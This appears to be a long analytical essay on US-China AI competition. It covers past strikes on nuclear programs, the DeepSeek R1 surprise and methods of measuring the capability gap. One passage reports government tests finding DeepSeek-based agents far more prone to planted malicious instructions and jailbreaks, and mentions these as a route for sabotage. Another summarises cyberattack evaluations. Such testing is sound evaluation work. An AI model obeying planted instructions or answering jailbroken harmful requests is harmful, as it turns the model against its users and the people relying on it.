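A decade before the attacks on Iran, scholars were debating whether to attack in similar terms. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig wrote in 2012 that a strike was the least bad option, because it would do little harm compared with an Iranian bomb. Debs and Monteiro disagreed with him about both the strike and the bomb. They argued that even a limited attack would do serious harm, because important Iranian facilities were deep underground or close to cities. They thought an attack was very unlikely to end the program, which might speed up afterwards.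 They also expected an Iranian bomb to change less than Kroenig feared, since American and Israeli nuclear weapons would deter Iran from using it and the United States already had few good options against Iran.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 even though American and Israeli judgments of how close Iran was to a weapon conflicted. Estimates of how long the strikes had delayed the program also conflicted. The length of the delay matters to whether the attack was worthwhile, because a strike that delays a program by a few months has to be repeated much sooner than one that delays it by the four or five years Robert Johnson expected in China's case.

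A strike can also make a rival's later progress harder to estimate. Robert Johnson expected that threats alone would lead China to protect its nuclear plants with air defenses, and he thought it would probably rebuild underground after an attack. When a country hides what it rebuilds, its enemies are less sure how much time they have. Their choice is then more like the one over Iraq, where fear of an unseen program strengthened the case for war.

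### Why the United States attacked some programs and not others

Estimates of how soon a rival would have a bomb do not explain why leaders attacked Iraq and Iran but not China. In September 1964 American leaders expected China to have a bomb within weeks, yet they did not attack. In 2003 they invaded Iraq without a reliable estimate of when it would have one. Under the strike condition, an attack is more tempting when time is short, so something else must have mattered more in these decisions.

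The expected toll of a war explains more. An attack on China risked war with a huge country and perhaps with its Soviet ally, while officials expected to defeat Iraq quickly. North Korea fits the same pattern. Iran fits it less well if Debs and Monteiro were right about the toll in 2013, though the governments that attacked in 2025 may have expected a lower one.

Doubts about the intelligence weighed against a raid on China's nuclear program but did little to discourage an invasion of Iraq, because the methods of attack differed. Bombers and commandos have to know where their targets are, so the possibility of undiscovered Chinese plants lowered the chance that a raid would succeed, and Robert Johnson counted it as a reason for restraint. An invading army can overthrow the government first and look for the weapons afterwards, so it didn't need to know in advance where Iraq might be hiding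 them.

A country leading in AI could not invade a nuclear-armed rival without intolerable losses. It would have to rely on sabotage or a limited strike, and it would need to know where the rival was doing the important work. Suspicion of a secret AI program might still frighten the leading country's government into acting, as suspicion of a secret weapons program did over Iraq, but the attack it could carry out would be less likely to work.

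### What changes when the target has nuclear weapons

Apart from China after its test, none of these countries had a usable nuclear arsenal when American leaders were deciding whether to attack. Robert Johnson wrote that once China had a stockpile, bombing its factories would leave the finished weapons intact. The United States would also have to attack airfields and missile sites, which would mean a much larger war, so from a military point of view it was better to act early.

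Some American officials remained interested in attacking China's nuclear program after 1964. In 1965 the Navy wrongly expected China to have missile submarines within a few years and proposed sinking the first one on its maiden voyage. But the president's senior advisers would no longer consider attacking the nuclear sites unless China first committed major aggression. The two attacks Levy lists were Israeli raids on countries without nuclear weapons, one on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the other on a Syrian facility in 2007.

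If the United States led in AI and China were its rival, the chance to attack early at low risk would have passed in 1964, when China tested its first nuclear weapon. The cases of Iraq and Iran are therefore poor guides to how willing a government would be to bomb Chinese data centers. They may be better guides to its willingness to use covert sabotage, if leaders believed they could keep it secret or that the target would not retaliate with force.

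The study of China suggests that even successful sabotage might leave the attacker unsure what it had achieved. Robert Johnson thought that the Chinese might say nothing about a raid and make superficial repairs, so that American photographs would not show whether a reactor still worked. A developer whose training run had been sabotaged could also keep quiet, and satellites would have no damaged building to photograph.

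## The DeepSeek surprise of January 2025

Many people first overestimated the American lead in AI and then underestimated it, although most of the evidence against both views was public at the time. In 2023 and much of 2024, prominent officials and executives described China as years behind. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched the best one OpenAI was selling, and within a week many people had decided that the American lead was gone.

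### "An eternity" ahead

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, publicly changed his estimate several times. In October 2023 he told a Harvard audience that the Chinese "didn't get to this AI space early enough," as The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported. He blamed a shortage of training data in Chinese and unfamiliarity with open source. In May 2024 he put the American lead at two to three years, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. He called a lead of that length "an eternity" in a Bloomberg interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*.

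Some people in China agreed. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were two years behind and that American chip restrictions had "definitely affected" them (Le, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*).

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was responsible for those restrictions. "We cannot let China get these chips. Period," she said in December 2023 (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). When an interviewer asked her the following April about an advanced chip from the Chinese company Huawei, she said it was "years behind" American chips and that the controls were working (CBS News, *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on U.S. microchip production*). Raimondo was talking about chips, but listeners could easily conclude that Chinese models must be years behind too.

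Schmidt had changed his mind before DeepSeek became famous. He told Bloomberg he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind, and "I'm now wrong," according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. Alibaba's Qwen was one of the models that convinced him. Back at Harvard in November 2024, he said the United States was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. In about six months, he had gone from overestimating the American lead to underestimating it. He also believed Chinese companies had matched American hardware with chips of their own, but DeepSeek was training its models on chips from the American company Nvidia.

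### V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their sale. High-Flyer spun off the company in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors saw no business model. By early 2025 it had about 150 employees, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

In December 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. This makes it much cheaper to train and run than a model of the same size that uses them all.

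On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3 to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program checked them, and the training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. In a first version, R1-Zero, this training raised the score on a mathematics contest for American high-school students from 15.6% to 77.9%.

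The table gives some of DeepSeek's own comparisons, in percent. The company took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

| Test | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | V3 | o1 (OpenAI) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school contest mathematics | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
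| Real software problems | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Obscure facts | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

Epoch AI counted 11 tests with scores for both o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and o1 scored higher on six. Two of those six were the same programming contest, scored in two ways. Epoch AI still thought o1 was probably somewhat better overall, since companies tend to publish the tests on which their own models do well. Patel and colleagues accused DeepSeek of leaving out the tests it didn't lead, but that can't be quite right, because DeepSeek published the six results in which o1 scored higher.

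### The market falls

DeepSeek's app topped Apple's App Store. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, and headlines compared R1 with Sputnik.

Nvidia's shares fell because investors believed AI would now need far fewer chips. They had read that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $6 million, when American companies were spending billions. That figure was in the V3 report, which had been public for a month, but investors ignored it until R1 and the app made DeepSeek famous.

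### Three numbers that people confused

In the argument that followed, people mixed up how good DeepSeek's models were, how much one training run cost, and how much the company had spent in total.

| Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| V3's lag behind American models | About 6 months | Epoch AI |
| The same | 7 to 10 months | Amodei |
| Final training of V3 | $5.576 million | DeepSeek, December 2024 |
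| Turning V3 into R1 | About $1 million | Epoch AI, early 2025 |
| The same | $294,000 | DeepSeek, September 2025 |
| DeepSeek's servers | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |
| Operating those servers | $944 million | Patel and colleagues |

The second estimate of the lag comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both estimates put the gap at far less than two years. Chinese developers may have done some catching up since Tsai and Schmidt gave their estimates the previous spring, but the gap was probably already well under two years then. If China had been 24 months behind in April 2024 and six months behind in January 2025, its developers would have covered 27 months of American progress in nine months, three times as fast as the Americans had.

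The $5.576 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's training. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI found the figure plausible, though many people suspected that the true one was higher. Epoch AI used V3's size and the amount of text it learned from to work out how many computing operations the training needed. The chips could have done that work in the reported time at only 23% of their top speed, so Epoch AI thought the training looked expensive, if anything.

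R1's additional cost stayed unknown until September 2025, when DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*. The company reported 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had needed, worth $294,000 at the same rental price. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's training compute because the amount was large, and the published figure counts against that suspicion. Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million was more than three times too high. It had assumed that the model produced 65,536 answers for each step of training, while *DeepSeek-R1* gives 512. Other mistakes must have offset most of that one, so an outsider can get close to the right cost without knowing much about how a rival trained its model.

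The new disclosure revived the confusion over DeepSeek's training costs. Reuters' *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025) said that R1 had cost only $294,000, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this was on top of the roughly $6 million for V3.

The $6 million was only part of the company's total spending. Patel and colleagues compared it to a single item on a product's bill of materials. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. That estimate is consistent with DeepSeek's report that it trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips in about two months. DeepSeek needed the rest to run its models for customers and to test ideas, most of which never reach a finished model.

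The capability gap measures the size of a lead. The cost of a training run shows how cheaply a follower can repeat what others have done, and the follower's total chips suggest whether it can keep up as models get larger. A government that judged China's resources by the $6 million training run would have thought DeepSeek far smaller than it was. Amodei guessed that the leading American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek.

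### Why the lead had not vanished

V3 beat GPT-4o on many tests, but GPT-4o was from May 2024. OpenAI had also already shown results for o3, which was much stronger than o1 but not yet available to customers. Patel and colleagues added that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model about as good as R1 a month earlier, and hardly anyone had noticed.

V3's low cost was also less surprising than it seemed. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. He judged V3 to be enough worse than the best American models of a year earlier to halve the expected cost again, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as they did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and an eighth of $40 million is $5 million. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, and only Anthropic knows exactly what its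 model cost, but Patel and colleagues also estimated that costs fall about fourfold each year.

R1's low price made it look more efficient than it was. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged $60, according to S&P Global. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin, and that DeepSeek was selling R1 for close to its running cost.

R1 also appeared at an unusually good time for a follower. Training models to reason was new, so every developer was still spending little on it, and small sums bought large improvements. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point". He and Patel and colleagues expected the gap to widen once the leaders were spending more, which Amodei put at hundreds of millions of dollars. A lag measured just after a new method appears may therefore be a poor guide to how long a lead will last.

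Some Americans thought that DeepSeek had caught up by copying. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers at *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not rule out copying, but told Scientific American that other laboratories had repeated enough of the work to show that DeepSeek probably did not need to copy. If Tunstall is right, cutting off access to American models would have slowed DeepSeek less than many people hoped.

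### The government's own test

On 30 September 2025 the US government published its own comparison, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested two versions of R1 and a newer model, V3.1, against three OpenAI models, including GPT-5, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 tests included some that CAISI had built with partners and kept private, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions.

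The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every test. Its advantage was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, so DeepSeek was no longer clearly cheaper.

The widest differences were in security. In simulations, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results don't measure the models' capability, but they might interest a state considering sabotage, because agents this easy to hijack would give it another way to attack a rival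 that relied on them.

Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind." That claim is stronger than the published results support. Solving over 20% more tasks could mean solving as few as 61 tasks to DeepSeek's 50, and NIST's announcement does not convert the difference into months. CAISI also tested only one Chinese developer, so its results could not show how far behind China as a whole was. (It has since tested DeepSeek's 2026 model, V4, according to NIST.) Still, CAISI could test DeepSeek's models because the company had published them, whereas American analysts in the 1950s had no Soviet missiles to test.

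### Intelligence or attention

*Beyond the Benchmarks*, a JPMorganChase report from 2026, concludes that R1 revealed how much of the competition "had been happening out of view." This is misleading about the models. In May 2024 DeepSeek had published V2, which introduced a method for using much less memory, and V3 later relied on that method. The V3 report that December explained how the model worked and how many chips had trained it, and anyone could download the model to test it. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually during 2024. Patel and colleagues had been writing about the company for months, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken notice of V3 when it came out.

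The surprise therefore came mostly from not paying attention. JPMorganChase gives a good explanation, which is that some American circles assumed China could imitate but not innovate. People who believed this had little reason to read DeepSeek's papers. The joke about the Soviet suitcase expressed a similar contempt in the 1940s.

Outsiders could find out how good V3 was without espionage, but they lacked information about DeepSeek's chips that espionage might have provided. Patel and colleagues believed the 50,000 chips included about 10,000 H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, but Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the export controls. Amodei could not be sure the total was right, and he corrected his earlier statement that all 50,000 were H100s.

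The public record does not show whether American intelligence agencies were also surprised. Raimondo and other officials may have seen classified estimates that were more accurate than their speeches. If so, the estimates did little to prepare the public or investors.

### Chips and money

Experts drew opposite conclusions about export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use scarce chips more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek did not have far fewer chips than American companies. He thought R1 made the controls more important, because future models would need millions of chips, and $100 billion worth would be much harder to smuggle than $1 billion worth.

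Some evidence supports the Brookings argument. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China with slower connections between chips, to comply with the controls, and DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into reducing the traffic over those connections. They would have needed to do less of this with H100s. But V3's other savings would have been just as useful to a company with unlimited chips. The controls had also hardly had time to work. China could buy H800s legally until October 2023, so a model trained on them in late 2024 is weak evidence of what the controls would do once those chips were out of date.

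The American government tightened and then loosened its restrictions on selling chips to China. Amodei had wanted it to ban the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell there. In April 2025 it began to require licenses for H20 sales, which stopped them in practice, and in July it agreed to grant the licenses. JPMorganChase describes a wider shift under Trump from denying China technology to selling American technology abroad. China's control of critical minerals and lobbying by American AI companies both contributed to that shift, so DeepSeek was at most one cause of it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 concentrated on developing American AI faster, and directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. The backers of Stargate, a project to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in American data centers, announced it the day after R1 came out, so they must have planned it earlier, although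 it is sometimes mentioned as a response to R1. China made self-reliance in chips a priority of its next five-year plan.

Companies did not cut back on chips, though the fall in Nvidia's shares had implied they would. J.P. Morgan's researchers estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. Recorded Future thought that Chinese advances, "whether real or speculative," were very likely encouraging such spending.

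There is no public sign that anyone in Washington considered using force against DeepSeek, and the company would have been a poor target. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025, and destroying the company's data centers would not have deleted those copies. An attack might have delayed the next model, but other developers could have built on the methods DeepSeek had published.

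### Was it a Sputnik moment?

R1 shocked the public about as much as Sputnik did, and people likewise used it to justify spending. But the Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States did, whereas R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Sputnik also came from a secret state program. DeepSeek, however, published so much that Patel and colleagues expected American companies to copy its improvements almost immediately, which would help the leaders stay ahead.

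Recorded Future prefers a comparison with the missile gap, partly because American leaders then had bad information about Soviet missiles. The comparison fits DeepSeek's chips, which outsiders could only guess at, but not its models. The initial mistake was also different, because many Americans in early 2024 overrated their lead, whereas during the missile gap they had underrated it.

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 is a closer match. In 2024 many people expected a shortage of advanced chips to hold China back, as American analysts had once expected a shortage of uranium ore to hold back the Soviet Union. DeepSeek made do with H800 chips. After both surprises, some Americans then overestimated the rival. But DeepSeek had posted its work on the internet, while the Soviet Union had kept its bomb program secret.

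## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eighteen months after another Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. The release restarted the argument about how far ahead the United States was. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see.

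Other estimates of the same model's lag ranged from weeks to half a year. flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put it at a couple of weeks and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional belief in a lag of six to eight months. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to do well on published tests, making it somewhat weaker elsewhere. Clark works for a competitor, but K3 was also much weaker in some fields than in others on later government tests.

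K3's launch shook the stock market, as R1's had, and American officials floated sanctions over the alleged theft of models, according to ChinaTechNews. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy as at a crossroads. K3 had dropped to ninth place by mid-September because American companies had released new models, as ABC News explained, and not because K3 had become worse.

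### What a percentage measures

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, reports the gap as a percentage. According to ChinaTechNews, Chinese models trailed American ones by 10% to 15% on average over the year before June 2026. The gap was 9% in May and fell to a record low of 6% in June, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a later figure of about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

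In April, Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026), while Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was still at least three times as high. Both figures could be right, because the percentage depends heavily on which tests are used. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same nine tests in April. The table shows six of the results in percent, with the gap as a share of GPT-5.5's score.

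| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school contest mathematics | 100 | 97 | 3% |
| Graduate-level science | 96 | 90 | 6% |
| Real software problems | 81 | 74 | 9% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 | 42% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 55% |

DeepSeek was therefore between 3% and 55% behind. The mathematics test is the least informative about the gap, because GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly and a better model could not have scored higher. As the leading models approach full marks on a test, the percentage gap shrinks even if the follower's relative position stays the same. This may explain some of the fall from 15% to 3%.

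A small gap also looks larger if one counts mistakes instead of correct answers. On the science test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was only 6% behind GPT-5.5, but it got 10% of the questions wrong, two and a half times GPT-5.5's 4%. Someone who needed reliable answers might care more about the difference in errors.

### Turning scores into months

Combined indices partly solve the problem of models scoring full marks, because they include hard tests as well as easy ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index between January and May 2026, which it converted into a lag of four months. Artificial Analysis publishes a similar index on a different scale, so point gaps on the two indices are not directly comparable.

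How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. At that rate, a Chinese model 7 points behind would be six months behind.

| Points the frontier gains per year | Lag for a gap of 7 points |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14 months |
| 14 | 6 months |
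| 28 | 3 months |

If American progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and the Chinese developer kept pace, the lag would fall from six months to three while the gap stayed at 7 points. The headline would be that China had halved the American lead. The lead would then stay at three months for as long as both sides kept improving at the same speed, but an official who took the drop for a trend might expect the lead to vanish within months. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, "but the months are denser now."

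Analysts also need a rule for deciding when a follower has caught up with an older model, because two models seldom have the same score. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November. K2.6 was about eight months behind if one counts from GPT-5, which it beat, but five months behind if one counts from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not matched. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's results and measure the distance between the lines, because companies release models at irregular intervals.

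Epoch AI's four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up with an older closed one. Its researchers redrew the test scores at random many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these trials. When they instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

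A model's score on an index can also change when the model itself has not. Epoch AI scored DeepSeek's V3.2 at 144.6 in an analysis with data up to December 2025, and at 146.5 in its May 2026 analysis. GPT-5 scored 150.0 both times, so the gap between the two models shrank from 5.4 points to 3.5. Epoch AI revised its statistical method again in November 2026 to estimate uncertainty better, according to its *Our latest work*.

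### Government tests

CAISI borrows its method from the study of school exams. It gives each model a number for ability, θ, and each task a number for difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's rating was 1260 and V4 Pro's was 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

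V4 Pro's rating put it level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only two months. Most of the difference came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 74% to Opus 4.6's 79% on a public test of software problems, but 44% to 60% on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private. Developers can deliberately prepare a model for a public test, and the test's questions can also end up in the training data by accident.

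CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is better evidence than DeepSeek's estimate of two months. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, and it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, and outsiders cannot check private tests. It also gave hacking as much weight as mathematics, which another tester might not do.

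A single rating still doesn't show differences between fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about level overall with an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking it was level with one from February 2026, a lag of about four months. The report also mentions that Z.ai had supplied special instructions for the mathematics tests, and that the model scored 5–10% lower without them. That difference is about as large as the whole gap Bloomberg Intelligence found between the two countries.

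K3 was further behind the frontier in hacking than in building websites. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. The testers warned that K3's overall hacking rating had a wide margin of error because they had based it on that test alone.

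A government that is considering sabotage, or fears it, should care more about these results than about K3's skill with websites. If it relied on the report that the American lead had nearly disappeared, it would overestimate what K3 could do in a cyberattack. But K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it was already dangerous to a weakly defended company.

Even a careful test can miss part of a lead if it ends too soon. AI agents do better when they get more computing time for a task. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, if a model's score is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on its ability. Newer models make better use of extra time, so allowing more of it widens the gap between them and older ones. Companies' own comparisons can also make a follower look stronger than it is. K3's published scores came from its highest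 effort setting, and thezvi says it typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Other estimates rest on expert judgment or on tests of a wider group of models. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said in China Daily that the gap was two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since narrowed to two to three months. Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, according to the Korean newspaper article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

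| Date | Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Chinese models, by public ratings | 3–6 months |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese models on its index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models on its index | 4 months, or 8 points |
| April 2026 | Stanford, in Caixin Global | Test performance | 2.7% |
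| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's tests | 2 months |
| Year before June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Test performance | 10–15% on average |
| May 2026 | The same | Test performance | 9% |
| June 2026 | The same | Test performance | 6% |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months, or 4 in hacking |
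| July 2026 | thezvi | Kimi K3, by personal judgment | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| By July 2026 | UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open-weight models | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Test performance | About 3% |
| October 2026 | Zhang, in China Daily | Chinese models, by personal judgment | 2–3 months |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in 박 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 points |
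| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Epoch AI's four-month and seven-month estimates come from the same index, but the four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, and the seven-month figure compares Chinese models with American ones. Open-weight and Chinese models overlap a good deal, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The two analyses also cover different periods and use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up.

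The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows between a follower's releases. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each one matches the American frontier of four months earlier. The lag is four months on release day and ten months just before the next release, with an average of seven. Journalists usually write about a model in its first week, when the lag is shortest.

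Accounting for these differences makes the estimates in months more consistent. The best public Chinese models were probably between three and eight months behind in 2026, and tests that developers could not practice for gave results toward the upper end. The shortest estimates came from sources with something to gain, such as DeepSeek, or from reactions to a new release.

### Chips and training compute

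Some analysts count chips instead, since a developer cannot tune its hardware to look better on a test. But chip counts can mislead, even for American companies. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 the American company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster, so an analyst who counted only chips would have missed about a third of the growth.

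Chinese totals are harder to estimate. Unlike Broadcom, Huawei, which makes the best-known Chinese AI chips, does not have to publish accounts for stock-market investors. An outsider has to estimate how many silicon wafers factories process for it, how many usable chips each wafer yields and how fast those chips are. If the highest plausible value for each is only twice the lowest, the highest estimate of Huawei's total computing power will be eight times the lowest. Recorded Future thought in May 2025 that China still had trouble making the most advanced chips, but that leaves a wide range of possible output.

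Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty, because everyone involved has a reason to hide them. Estimates of DeepSeek's H100s ranged from none to about 10,000, even though the company is closely studied.

Even an exact count of a country's chips would not show how many its best developer could use. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American laboratories together use probably less than half of the world's AI compute. Suppose one country has 10 million chips and its best laboratory gets a tenth of them, while a rival has 2 million and gives half to a single project. Each project would have 1 million chips, although the first country has five times as many in total.

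Compute is also a poor guide to how good a model is. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six months later, got about the same score with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24, or roughly one eighty-sixth as many. Part of the difference comes from developers finding methods every year that need less compute. Another reason, which Epoch AI describes, is that an operation used to teach a model to reason can improve it far more than one used in its initial training. Total compute counts both kinds of operation equally, so it doesn't show this difference.

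Outside estimates of compute can also be too high, as those for Anthropic typically were. The figure Kaplan gave, fewer than 10^26 operations, covers most of the company's 2026 models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Even so, a Chinese company could train a model with 10^26 operations. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours, and Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10^24 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 82 million chip-hours. The 50,000 chips that Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek and its parent company shared could do the work in about ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because this estimate assumes that DeepSeek would stop serving customers and could run a cluster 24 times as large as the one it used for V3 without losing efficiency.

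High estimates of American compute can make a lead look safer than it is and lead officials to focus on restricting chips when the leader's real advantage is its methods. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of its recent progress to better algorithms. Algorithms are much easier to transfer to a rival than data centers, because a spy or a departing employee could take them.

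### Models that outsiders cannot test

The test scores above cover only models that companies have released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The report draws on more than two dozen sources but gives no measurements. Some of the models' work is public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for over 150 years.

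Anthropic's own charts support the report. They include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Epoch AI had warned in May that its estimate might understate the gap, partly because leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

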